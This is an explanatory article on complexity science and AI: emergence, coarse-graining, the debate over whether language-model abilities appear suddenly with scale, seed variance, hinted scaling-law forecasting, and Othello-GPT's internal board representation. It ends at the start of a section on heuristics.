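# Complexity Science and AI: Emergence, Combinatorial Explosion and the Limits of Human Understanding

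## What complexity science studies and why it is applied to AI

Complexity science studies systems whose many parts interact in ways that make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer from the parts. Common examples are weather, ant colonies, economies and brains. Physicists, biologists and economists all use the field's ideas, which include emergence, feedback and nonlinearity, but it has no single founding theory. AI researchers have applied the same ideas to large neural networks, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, because the engineers who build such a network can read every number inside it and still often fail to predict or explain what it does.

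### Complex systems and merely complicated ones

Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and helped to found AI research, gave a definition of complex systems that is still used. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a complex system as one with a large number of parts that "interact in a nonsimple way", so that the properties of the whole are hard to infer even for someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. Simon thought this difficulty was practical, since the laws of the parts still govern the whole. A scientist could therefore be a reductionist in principle and a holist in practice.

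A system can have many parts without being complex in this sense. The AI Safety Book's *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, teaching material from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, illustrates the difference with two examples. A broken refrigerator is merely complicated, because although a repairer may need to investigate, the fault is in some component, and fixing that component solves the problem. Plastic pollution, by contrast, is complex. When one university campus banned single-use water bottles, people bought more sugary bottled drinks because they often forgot their reusable bottles. No component was faulty, but people adapted to the ban in a way that caused unintended harm. The distinction is not sharp, and a refrigerator might look complex to someone who knew nothing about refrigeration.

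Simon also had a reason to think that complex systems may be understandable. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by phone calls. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Hora completes about 90% of the assemblies he starts, while Tempus completes only 44 watches per million he starts and takes roughly 4,000 times as long per watch. Simon inferred that complex things which evolve will mostly be hierarchies of stable parts. Such hierarchies are easier to understand because scientists can study one level while treating the level below as elementary. Nobody assembles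 a neural network part by part, so researchers have to examine it to find out whether it contains anything like Hora's subassemblies.

### Emergence, with a fluid as the example

In the broadest sense of emergence, a whole has properties that its parts lack. For example, a cup of water has a viscosity, a measure of how easily it flows, but a single water molecule does not. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, points out that this definition includes too much. A circle has a shape that its individual points lack, but that shape follows directly from the points all lying at the same distance from a centre. Philosophers therefore distinguish two narrower kinds of emergence.

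On Bedau's account, a property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their interactions but can be derived only by working through those interactions step by step, as a computer simulation does. The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Running the rule produces patterns called gliders that move across the grid, although the rule doesn't mention them. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, defines a property as strongly emergent when truths about the whole do not follow from truths about the parts even in principle, and thinks consciousness is the only clear example. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any part in contemporary science. Claims about what AI systems can do require only weak emergence, since a network's behaviour is arithmetic that anyone with the numbers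 can repeat.

Chalmers and Bedau define weak emergence differently, and the difference matters for AI. Chalmers calls high-level facts weakly emergent when they are unexpected given the low-level rules, and he accepts that this makes emergence partly a psychological property. Bedau's definition requires that there be no shortcut for calculating those facts from the rules, which does not depend on the observer. Someone who says that an AI ability "emerged" may mean only that it surprised people, and surprise by itself is weak evidence about the system.

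Complexity scientists usually look for a simpler description of a system. A glass of water holds roughly 10²⁵ molecules, and describing them individually requires a position and a momentum for each one. Fluid dynamics describes the same water with a handful of bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables that still predict what the system does is called coarse-graining, and a set of rules stated in the summary variables is an effective theory. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) treats such a compressed, still predictive description as the minimum sign of emergence. Emergence in this sense does not require a sudden change. In writing about AI, however, "emergence" very often means that a new ability appears abruptly as models grow, which is a different claim that needs different evidence.

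Mathematicians took a very long time to establish how the two descriptions of a fluid fit together. Between Newton's laws for single particles and the Navier-Stokes equations for a flowing substance is a statistical description, the Boltzmann equation, which gives the likelihood of finding particles at given places and speeds. Physicists have long regarded all three as compatible views of one gas (Quanta Magazine, 2025), but nobody had proved the whole chain until Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) did so for hard spheres that bounce off one another, in *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*. Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, accepts the mathematics but objects to the physics. The proof lets the particles' diameter ε shrink to zero while their number N grows, holding N × ε^(d−1) at a fixed value α, where d is the number of dimensions. The share of space that the particles fill is proportional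 to N × ε^d, which equals α × ε, so it also goes to zero. The proof therefore covers an extremely thin gas but not water.

Engineers had meanwhile relied on the fluid equations for well over a century. So an effective theory can be reliable long before anyone derives it from the parts. The derivation can be very hard even when the parts are identical balls that obey one law, and the parts of a neural network are not identical.

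### "More is different"

*More Is Different*, by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972), gave this line of thought its slogan. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knows those laws can reconstruct the world from them. He argued that new properties appear at each scale and need research of their own.

Anderson's simplest illustration is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second, so over time the molecule has no preferred direction, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide, about twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and when Anderson wrote, nobody had seen it flip at a measurable rate. Sugar, with about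 40 atoms, never flips, and living things make it with only one handedness. The same laws govern every molecule in the series, but a chemist who works with sugar has to take its handedness as a fact, because assuming symmetry would not help. Anderson's other example is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals. Physicists knew all the laws needed to explain it about 30 years before they succeeded in doing so.

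Anderson was cautious about extending the idea, though people who quote the slogan about AI tend to omit this. He wrote that there might be no useful parallel between complexity in simple physical systems and in truly complex biological and cultural ones, except that analyzing a system into its parts is generally far easier than predicting the system from them.

### Nonlinearity, feedback and adaptation

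The whole is hard to work out largely because of nonlinearity, which means that the size of an effect is not proportional to the size of its cause. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) defines a function f as linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(cx) = c × f(x) for any constant c, and as nonlinear if either equation fails. One can study the causes in a linear system separately and add up the results, but this is not safe in a nonlinear system.

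Chaos is not the same as complexity, since a single variable is enough to produce it. An example is the logistic map, a formula that biologists use for population size. Next year's population is r × x × (1 − x), where x is this year's population as a fraction of the maximum and r is a growth rate. When r is 4, a population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.530 after ten steps, while one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.996. The system is chaotic because a small difference in the starting value leads to a large difference later.

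The logistic map also contains a feedback loop, a chain of effects that ends up changing its own starting point, because each year's result becomes the next year's input. Predators and prey form a larger loop. Successful hunts reduce the number of prey, the shortage makes hunting harder, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles that neither drives alone.

In a complex adaptive system, such as a market, an immune system or a brain, the parts also change in response to their surroundings, by learning or by evolution. According to Krakauer and colleagues, elaborate behaviour in a gas or a crystal comes from simple, nearly identical parts, whereas in an adaptive system it comes largely from a rich environment that has shaped each part separately. They class language models as adaptive systems.

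### How a neural network comes to do what it does

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The parameters stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

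Training is the process that sets the parameters. It starts from random values and needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For each parameter the computer works out the slope of the loss, that is, how much the loss would rise if the parameter rose slightly, and then moves the parameter a small step the other way:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter by subtracting the slope of the loss multiplied by the learning rate. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, for example, the parameter falls by 0.02. A training run repeats this step an enormous number of times. The slope for each parameter depends on the current values of the others, so each step changes the slopes for the next. Stein and Raidl identify this as a feedback loop of the kind found in natural complex systems.

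A language model's basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model reads some text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did follow, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Later stages of training reward helpful or correct answers, but they adjust the same parameters in much the same way.

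When engineers train a program instead of designing one, they do not write down how to translate or add. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) gives copying as an example. A system that summarises news stories has to repeat names that were not in its training data. In 2017 one group of engineers built a copying mechanism into their network for this purpose. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has no such mechanism. Its inventors let each step of the computation use any earlier word, mainly so that the network would run efficiently on parallel chips, and the ability to copy emerged when people trained it on text. Conversely, engineers have designed several networks to use very long texts, but tests suggest that these networks often make little use of the distant parts.

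Chalmers drew a similar distinction in a 1990 note. He wrote that an ordinary business program's behaviour does not feel emergent, because a programmer put all the intricacy there by hand, whereas a neural network gets interesting behaviour from simple units combined in simple ways. That was a fair description of the networks of 1990, but it fits language models less well, because training has tuned their billions of parameters to a vast body of human writing. Much of their intricacy came from that text, so Chalmers's phrase "something for nothing" is no longer quite right.

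### How the complexity view reached AI

Neural networks were part of complexity science well before they were commercial products. The physicist John Hopfield's 1982 network, which recalls a whole stored pattern from a fragment, belongs to the same literature as work on flocking birds and self-organising chemicals. The Santa Fe Institute, founded in New Mexico in 1984 with Anderson among its early participants, became a centre for this research. Bedau listed neural networks among the field's methods.

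The newer argument concerns networks that people already use and do not understand. In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside told AI safety researchers that deep networks have the features of a complex system: functions spread over many units, many weak nonlinear connections, and an internal organisation that nobody specifies. They concluded that inspecting a system's design will not reveal all the ways it can fail. Jacob Steinhardt, who credits Hendrycks as an early proponent of this view, argued in *Complex systems are hard to control* that straightforward attempts to steer such systems have unintended consequences. Holtzman and colleagues wrote that researchers should catalogue what models do before trying to explain it neuron by neuron. They compared the difficulty of skipping this step to that of studying organic chemistry without any knowledge of biology.

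Researchers since then have disagreed about how useful it is to compare AI with complex systems. Krakauer and colleagues, writing from the Santa Fe Institute itself, hold that most talk of emergence in language models has little to do with the technical concept, and that the terms "learning" and "compression" describe the same facts well enough. Stein and Raidl think the comparison is useful, at least for training. Others use the idea of emergence more loosely. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) declares an interdisciplinary consensus that intelligence is emergent and supports it with a list of precedents going back to 1875. The list shows that many fields have met a similar pattern, but it gives no way to check whether a particular network has it. *Networked AI* (2026), on large groups of connected AI systems, acknowledges that a formal definition of collective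 intelligence is among the things still missing.

Simon warned in 1962 that an analogy between systems is only as good as the similarity behind it. The first step is therefore to separate the complexity ideas that make falsifiable claims about AI from those that only supply a vocabulary.

The other question is how far human understanding of AI falls short, and what anyone can do about it. AI developers can record every activation, rerun the same input and change one parameter at a time, whereas meteorologists can never measure the whole atmosphere. Holtzman and colleagues expect this access to make language models much easier to study than brains, but developers still cannot explain much of what their models do.

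## Whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Of the claims about AI that use the word "emergence", the easiest to test is that new abilities appear suddenly as models grow. The claim attracted attention because a language model's overall error shows no such jumps. Researchers describe that error with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error or score from its size, data or computing budget. A common version is

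loss = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. As N and D grow, the loss falls steadily towards E. It would be natural to expect individual skills to improve just as steadily.

### The 2022 claim

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. Scores stay near the level of random guessing up to some model size, then climb well above it. They compared this to a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's organisation as a condition such as temperature or size passes a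 threshold.

The best-known case is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models. Each model saw a few solved sums in its prompt and then had to answer a new one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports scores of 1% for the model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for the one with 13 billion and 80% for the one with 175 billion. OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives 80.2% for the largest model, which also got every two-digit sum right.

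The spacing of the models exaggerates the jump somewhat. The 13-billion-parameter model is about twice the size of the 6-billion one, but the 175-billion model is more than 13 times the size of the 13-billion one, and GPT-3 had no model in between. If the score rose evenly across that gap, it gained about 19 points with each doubling in size, compared with about 6 points per doubling before. That is still a marked acceleration, but three models are too few to tell whether the score rose suddenly or gradually.

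Other cases were harder to foresee. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when shown a single example, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that the network's basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the design change they had suggested, but only at 540 billion parameters.

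Wei and colleagues did not claim that any ability requires a particular model size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher scored above chance with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla did so with 70 billion after a similar amount of training computation. One team found that training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but another team soon made the technique work on smaller models of a different design.

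### How scoring can turn steady progress into a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from the smooth fall in loss, which means a smooth rise in p, the probability that the model gives to the correct token. But a test of addition usually gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If each token is right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, an answer of L tokens is right with probability

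p × p × … × p = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Wrong tokens expected in ten | Answers entirely right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, but the share of fully correct answers barely moves at first and then climbs to 35%. Small tests make the rise look even more sudden. A model with a true score of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of getting nothing right on a test of 100 questions, so a researcher would probably record a zero and conclude that the ability was absent.

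The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, a forgotten carry can make more than one digit of a sum wrong. If errors always occurred together, the score would equal p and exact-match scoring would create no jump. Real tasks presumably lie between these extremes.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring. Under exact match, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. Performance improved much more smoothly when they scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models scored above chance.

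Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the 2022 examples. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the correct option is the model's most probable one and 0 otherwise. This is weaker evidence that the scoring rules caused the jumps than it seems, because most jumps would appear under the rules that most tests use, whatever caused them. The researchers tested the explanation more directly with Google's LaMDA models, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

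Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a cutoff they chose, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this in 2022, when they warned that exact-match scoring might make small improvements look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was already falling in models whose scores were still close to random.

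### What the reply leaves unexplained

The p^L argument shows that a sharp curve can appear without a sharp change in the model. It doesn't explain why p rises on a given task, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not ruled out genuine emergent abilities.

Some jumps in ability still appear when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' scores on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, over the course of training. Accuracy stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then it rose. The probability of the correct option and the Brier score began to improve at the same point. Neither measure has a cutoff that could make gradual improvement look sudden, and each answer is a single choice, so the result isn't distorted by scoring a long chain of tokens.

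Berti and colleagues describe another case, in which Gu and others (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them, even when each fact appeared thousands of times in training. Above that share it began to learn them, and the transition was visible in the loss itself.

Other evidence against Schaeffer and colleagues is less solid. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a score based on the sequences of words that a translation shares with a reference text. They treat BLEU as a continuous measure, but the appendix to the 2023 paper shows that it can be far from continuous. BLEU normally checks sequences of up to four words, so a perfect three-word translation gets zero because it contains no four-word sequence. A jump in BLEU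 could therefore be another result of the scoring method.

Berti and colleagues have a better objection to token edit distance. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Partial credit for the correct digits measures how closely the answer resembles the right one, which doesn't help someone who needs the sum. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues more generally that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a computer program passes its tests, and that it is unclear whether smoother measures can predict them. Researchers may also find the smooth measure only after the jump, when they know where to look.

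Loss can improve smoothly even when larger models seem to understand something that smaller ones don't. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) tested models of different sizes on the names of the first and second US presidents. The smallest model gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, as if they had learned that the answer was a president but not which one. Only still larger models told the two questions apart. The loss on the correct answer improved smoothly throughout.

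By November 2026, the field review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) had concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. The review leaves open which of the remaining jumps reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. Krakauer and colleagues hold that scores alone can't answer that, because emergence in their sense requires a new, simpler description of what happens inside the model.

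### The same model trained many times

Most graphs in this dispute are also weak because each point comes from a single training run. Training involves chance, since the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples are random. A number called the seed determines both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the same models repeatedly with different seeds to measure how much the results varied.

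Zhao and colleagues' simplest experiments used small networks trained from scratch to count or to add. The addition networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers, so they needed a method that works on longer numbers than they had seen. The researchers trained 200 networks of each size for addition and 250 for counting. At many sizes, one group of networks did well, another did badly and few fell in between. On the counting task, performance jumped suddenly as the networks grew with one random seed and followed an almost straight line with another, although the training data and settings were the same.

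An invented example shows how this produces a jump. Suppose that a failed training run scores 0% and a successful one scores 90%, and that the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five model sizes. The average score then climbs evenly, from 9% to 81%. But a developer who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 0% or 90%, probably with an abrupt switch somewhere in the middle. The jump is real for that series of models, since each one either has the skill or lacks it, but the chance of a model having the skill rises gradually with size.

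In the addition experiments, the share of networks that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually with size, as did the average score of those networks, but the most common score jumped. The chance of success did change abruptly in one case. On the longer sums, no network with fewer than three layers succeeded, but some with three layers did. So there was a minimum size, but it was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, and someone who looked at single runs would have put the threshold too high.

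Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in two language tasks. For MMLU, they took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last layers with random values and continued training on a mixture of news text and exam questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero. At 10%, its runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Every run of the smaller model scored roughly 25% or higher once the share exceeded 20%, and every run of the larger model did so at 10%.

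The other task was to turn statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a cruder rule based on word order. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the two rules. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the word-order rule.

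The two peaks remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring did not cause them. On MMLU, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). The loss on the general training text had only one peak, so this ordinary measure of progress did not show that the runs had split into groups.

This is good evidence that a single curve can mislead in either direction, but it comes from small models. Nobody has trained GPT-3 80 times, so we don't know whether its sudden improvement at addition was partly luck. The MMLU experiment also tests a modest skill. Models that scored near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format at all, so much of the "breakthrough" was learning to give a valid answer.

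Chance may also help explain a result that seems to contradict the 2022 claim. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on twelve tests and found no sharp transition on any test. These models differ in design and training data as well as in luck. If each family improved suddenly at a different size, the average across families would still rise gradually.

### How often task scores follow a scaling law

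Even if abilities don't jump suddenly, developers may be unable to predict what the next model will be able to do, because the score on a task may not follow any usable trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier project that had tested models of many sizes on 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its score was close to a straight-line function of the loss, after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met that standard.

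The other 28 tasks were unpredictable in several ways, and sudden breakthroughs were only one of them. On some tasks larger models did worse, on some the score rose and fell, and on others it was very noisy or showed no trend. A better scoring rule for breakthroughs would therefore not remove the unpredictability.

The trend on a given task also depended on details of the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that shared ten tasks. On a test of common-sense questions, the score rose and fell irregularly in one project but closely followed a law in the other, which used a different network design and number of answer options. On a reading test, one project showed no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The 39% figure comes from a single set of experiments, so it should not be treated as a general rate, but it does show that developers have to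 check that a law holds for a particular task before relying on it.

Some of the disorder may come from training models with poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training starts, such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and looked for a scaling law in their training loss. They found no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, which makes small experiments look more chaotic than they would with well-chosen settings.

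That result concerns loss, and inferring ability from loss remains problematic. The 2026 work assumes that models with the same loss on the same training data will have the same abilities. The MMLU runs of Zhao and colleagues are hard to reconcile with this assumption, because their exam scores split into two groups even though their training losses formed only one.

### Forecasting with hints

On difficult tasks, small models score close to zero, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this by giving each model a measured amount of help, called the hint level H, and recording how the score changes as H increases. At H = 0, the test is the original one.

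They tried three ways of giving hints. Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and H is the fraction shown. Masking shows the solution with some words blanked out, and H is the fraction of words left visible. Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible token. Logit mixing adds H times the teacher's scores to the small model's, so the teacher has more influence as H rises.

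Scores rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored near zero without hints. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models in the Delphi series scored near zero until their training computation reached about 10²² FLOPs (arithmetic operations). With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored more than 7%. The hints revealed differences between models that all scored near zero on the ordinary test.

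More help also had much the same effect as a larger model, which makes it possible to describe both with one formula:

score(C, H) = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of the training computation, so it equals 20 for a model that used 10²⁰ FLOPs. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A is the upper limit that the score approaches, B is the lower end of the S-curve, and F is the minimum score. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the increase in C that has the same effect as raising H by 1. If the ratio were 2, raising H by 1 would have the same effect as using a hundred times as much computation. To forecast how a larger model will do without help, researchers fit the six constants to small models at every hint level, then insert the larger model's C and set H to zero.

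The most striking test used Delphi and logit mixing. The teacher, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had the worked solution in its prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, none of which scored above 2% unaided. The formula forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs, a thousand times as much, to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and the forecast was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs.

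The method also worked on several families of released models, using harder tests from the American mathematics competition AIME and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Across all the families and tests, the median forecasting error fell from 21 points to 4.3. Standard forecasts can be far off when the small models score near zero, because almost any curve fits. In one case, the standard law, fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models, predicted a score close to 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

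The 2022 definition says that nobody can predict an emergent ability by extending the trend from smaller models. For these tests, at least, small models did contain the information needed for a forecast, but the ordinary scores did not show it. However, all the larger models already existed when van Adrichem and colleagues made their forecasts, so the method has not yet been tested by forecasting a model's abilities before it is trained.

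A hint is useful for forecasting only if it reveals differences between models that score equally badly without it. Van Adrichem and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately bad hint that replaces the model's answer with the correct one a fraction H of the time. Scores rise steadily with H, but two models that score zero unaided get the same score at every hint level, so the hints don't improve the forecast.

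Chance also affects these forecasts. At each computing budget below the largest, van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the scores of three Delphi models with different seeds. They trained some of these models themselves to fill out the original series. Over nine choices of which models to include in the fit, the forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average, compared with 10.2 points with one model per budget. They had only one model at 10²³ FLOPs, so part of the 25.9% they were trying to predict may be due to chance.

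The bigger restriction is that someone has to supply the help. Truncation and masking need a correct solution to every problem, and a weak model may not be able to use one. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% under truncation, even when given the whole solution except the final answer. Logit mixing needs a stronger model, or teacher, that divides text into the same tokens. When van Adrichem and colleagues had to choose a teacher from within the family they were studying, the forecasts were poor. Delphi is also the only family they studied that researchers built as a proper series, with one recipe at every size.

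Van Adrichem and colleagues got the solutions for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam from leading models of 2026. They used 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they kept only those for which they could generate a correct solution. These forecasts therefore concern how weaker models catch up with what stronger ones can already do. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to supply solutions, so it would need people to write them. That may be feasible for mathematics, but it is harder for a long task that nobody has completed. For long tasks, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt as the hint, but this also requires a successful attempt.

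The method's main limitation is that it can forecast scores only on tests that someone has already written, so it cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test. Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that developers probably do not know the full range of tasks their models can perform, because they do not train for most of those tasks individually. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes releasing a model and watching how people use it as one of the best ways to identify new abilities, but this finds only abilities the model already has.

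## Whether a simpler description forms inside a trained network

A jump in a test score is a fact about a network's output. Krakauer and colleagues argue that no score, however surprising, shows emergence by itself. They would use the word only when a network performs a task well and does so through new coarse-grained variables inside it, which predict its behaviour without the individual weights and activations. Such variables "screen off" the detail. In symbols,

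P(behaviour | coarse variables and detail) = P(behaviour | coarse variables)

so someone who already knows the coarse variables can't improve the prediction by learning the detail too. A plumber who knows the pressure in a pipe gains nothing from the position of each water molecule.

### The five conditions

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and hold that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them are met.

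| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description |
| Criticality | A rapid or discontinuous change, such as a phase transition, produces a new organisation of this kind |
| Compression | The system uses a compressed internal representation to work more accurately or efficiently |
| Novel bases | The system finds new basic elements, a sort of internal alphabet, for encoding regularities |
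| Generalisation | Abilities that the system gains from one task help it with different tasks |

An unusual error curve does not by itself show emergence. In double descent, for example, a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. Krakauer and colleagues reject this as evidence of emergence because ordinary linear regression can produce the same curve. They are more persuaded by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the peak of the error coincided with a reorganisation inside the network, seen as a change in the statistical pattern of its weights.

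Internal evidence is especially important for language models because they acquire their structure from training text. Krakauer and colleagues call a gas or a crystal a "knowledge-out" system, because nobody put its elaborate behaviour in. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure, though nobody designed or trained it to. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, and its abilities might be little more than a copy of structure already in its training text. In the extreme case, the network would have a separate internal variable for every regularity in its data, with no coarse-graining. A sudden improvement doesn't rule this out, since a half-written program may also do nothing until the programmer adds the last loop, and nobody would call its first successful run emergent.

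### An Othello board inside a network

The best-known test case is a network that plays Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of tokens, one per move, with no information about the rules or the shape of the board.

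On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one opening move, a quarter of all possible games. This copy's top choice was illegal 0.02% of the time on the excluded games.

They then trained probes, small programs that predict the state of each square from the network's activations. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified about 26%. But a probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one square changed, and checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on that board. In 1,000 ordinary positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared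 with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board state themselves from other information in the activations. Later research largely resolved this concern by using linear probes, which only take weighted sums and so can compute much less themselves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, report that linear probes reach over 99% accuracy in the later layers. Labelling each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white made this possible.

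Krakauer and colleagues still wrote that there was only weak evidence that the internal board causes the network's predictions. This assessment is hard to reconcile with the editing experiments, which other teams have repeated with linear probes.

The board is a good example of compression because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. The legal moves depend only on that position and whose turn it is, so the network can ignore the rest of the game's history. There is much less evidence for the scaling condition. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer network chose legal moves about 95% of the time, while larger ones exceeded 99%. Probes recovered the board from the one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of an eight-layer network. These results don't suggest that the board appears only above some threshold of size.

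### Whether the board comes from a "bag of heuristics"

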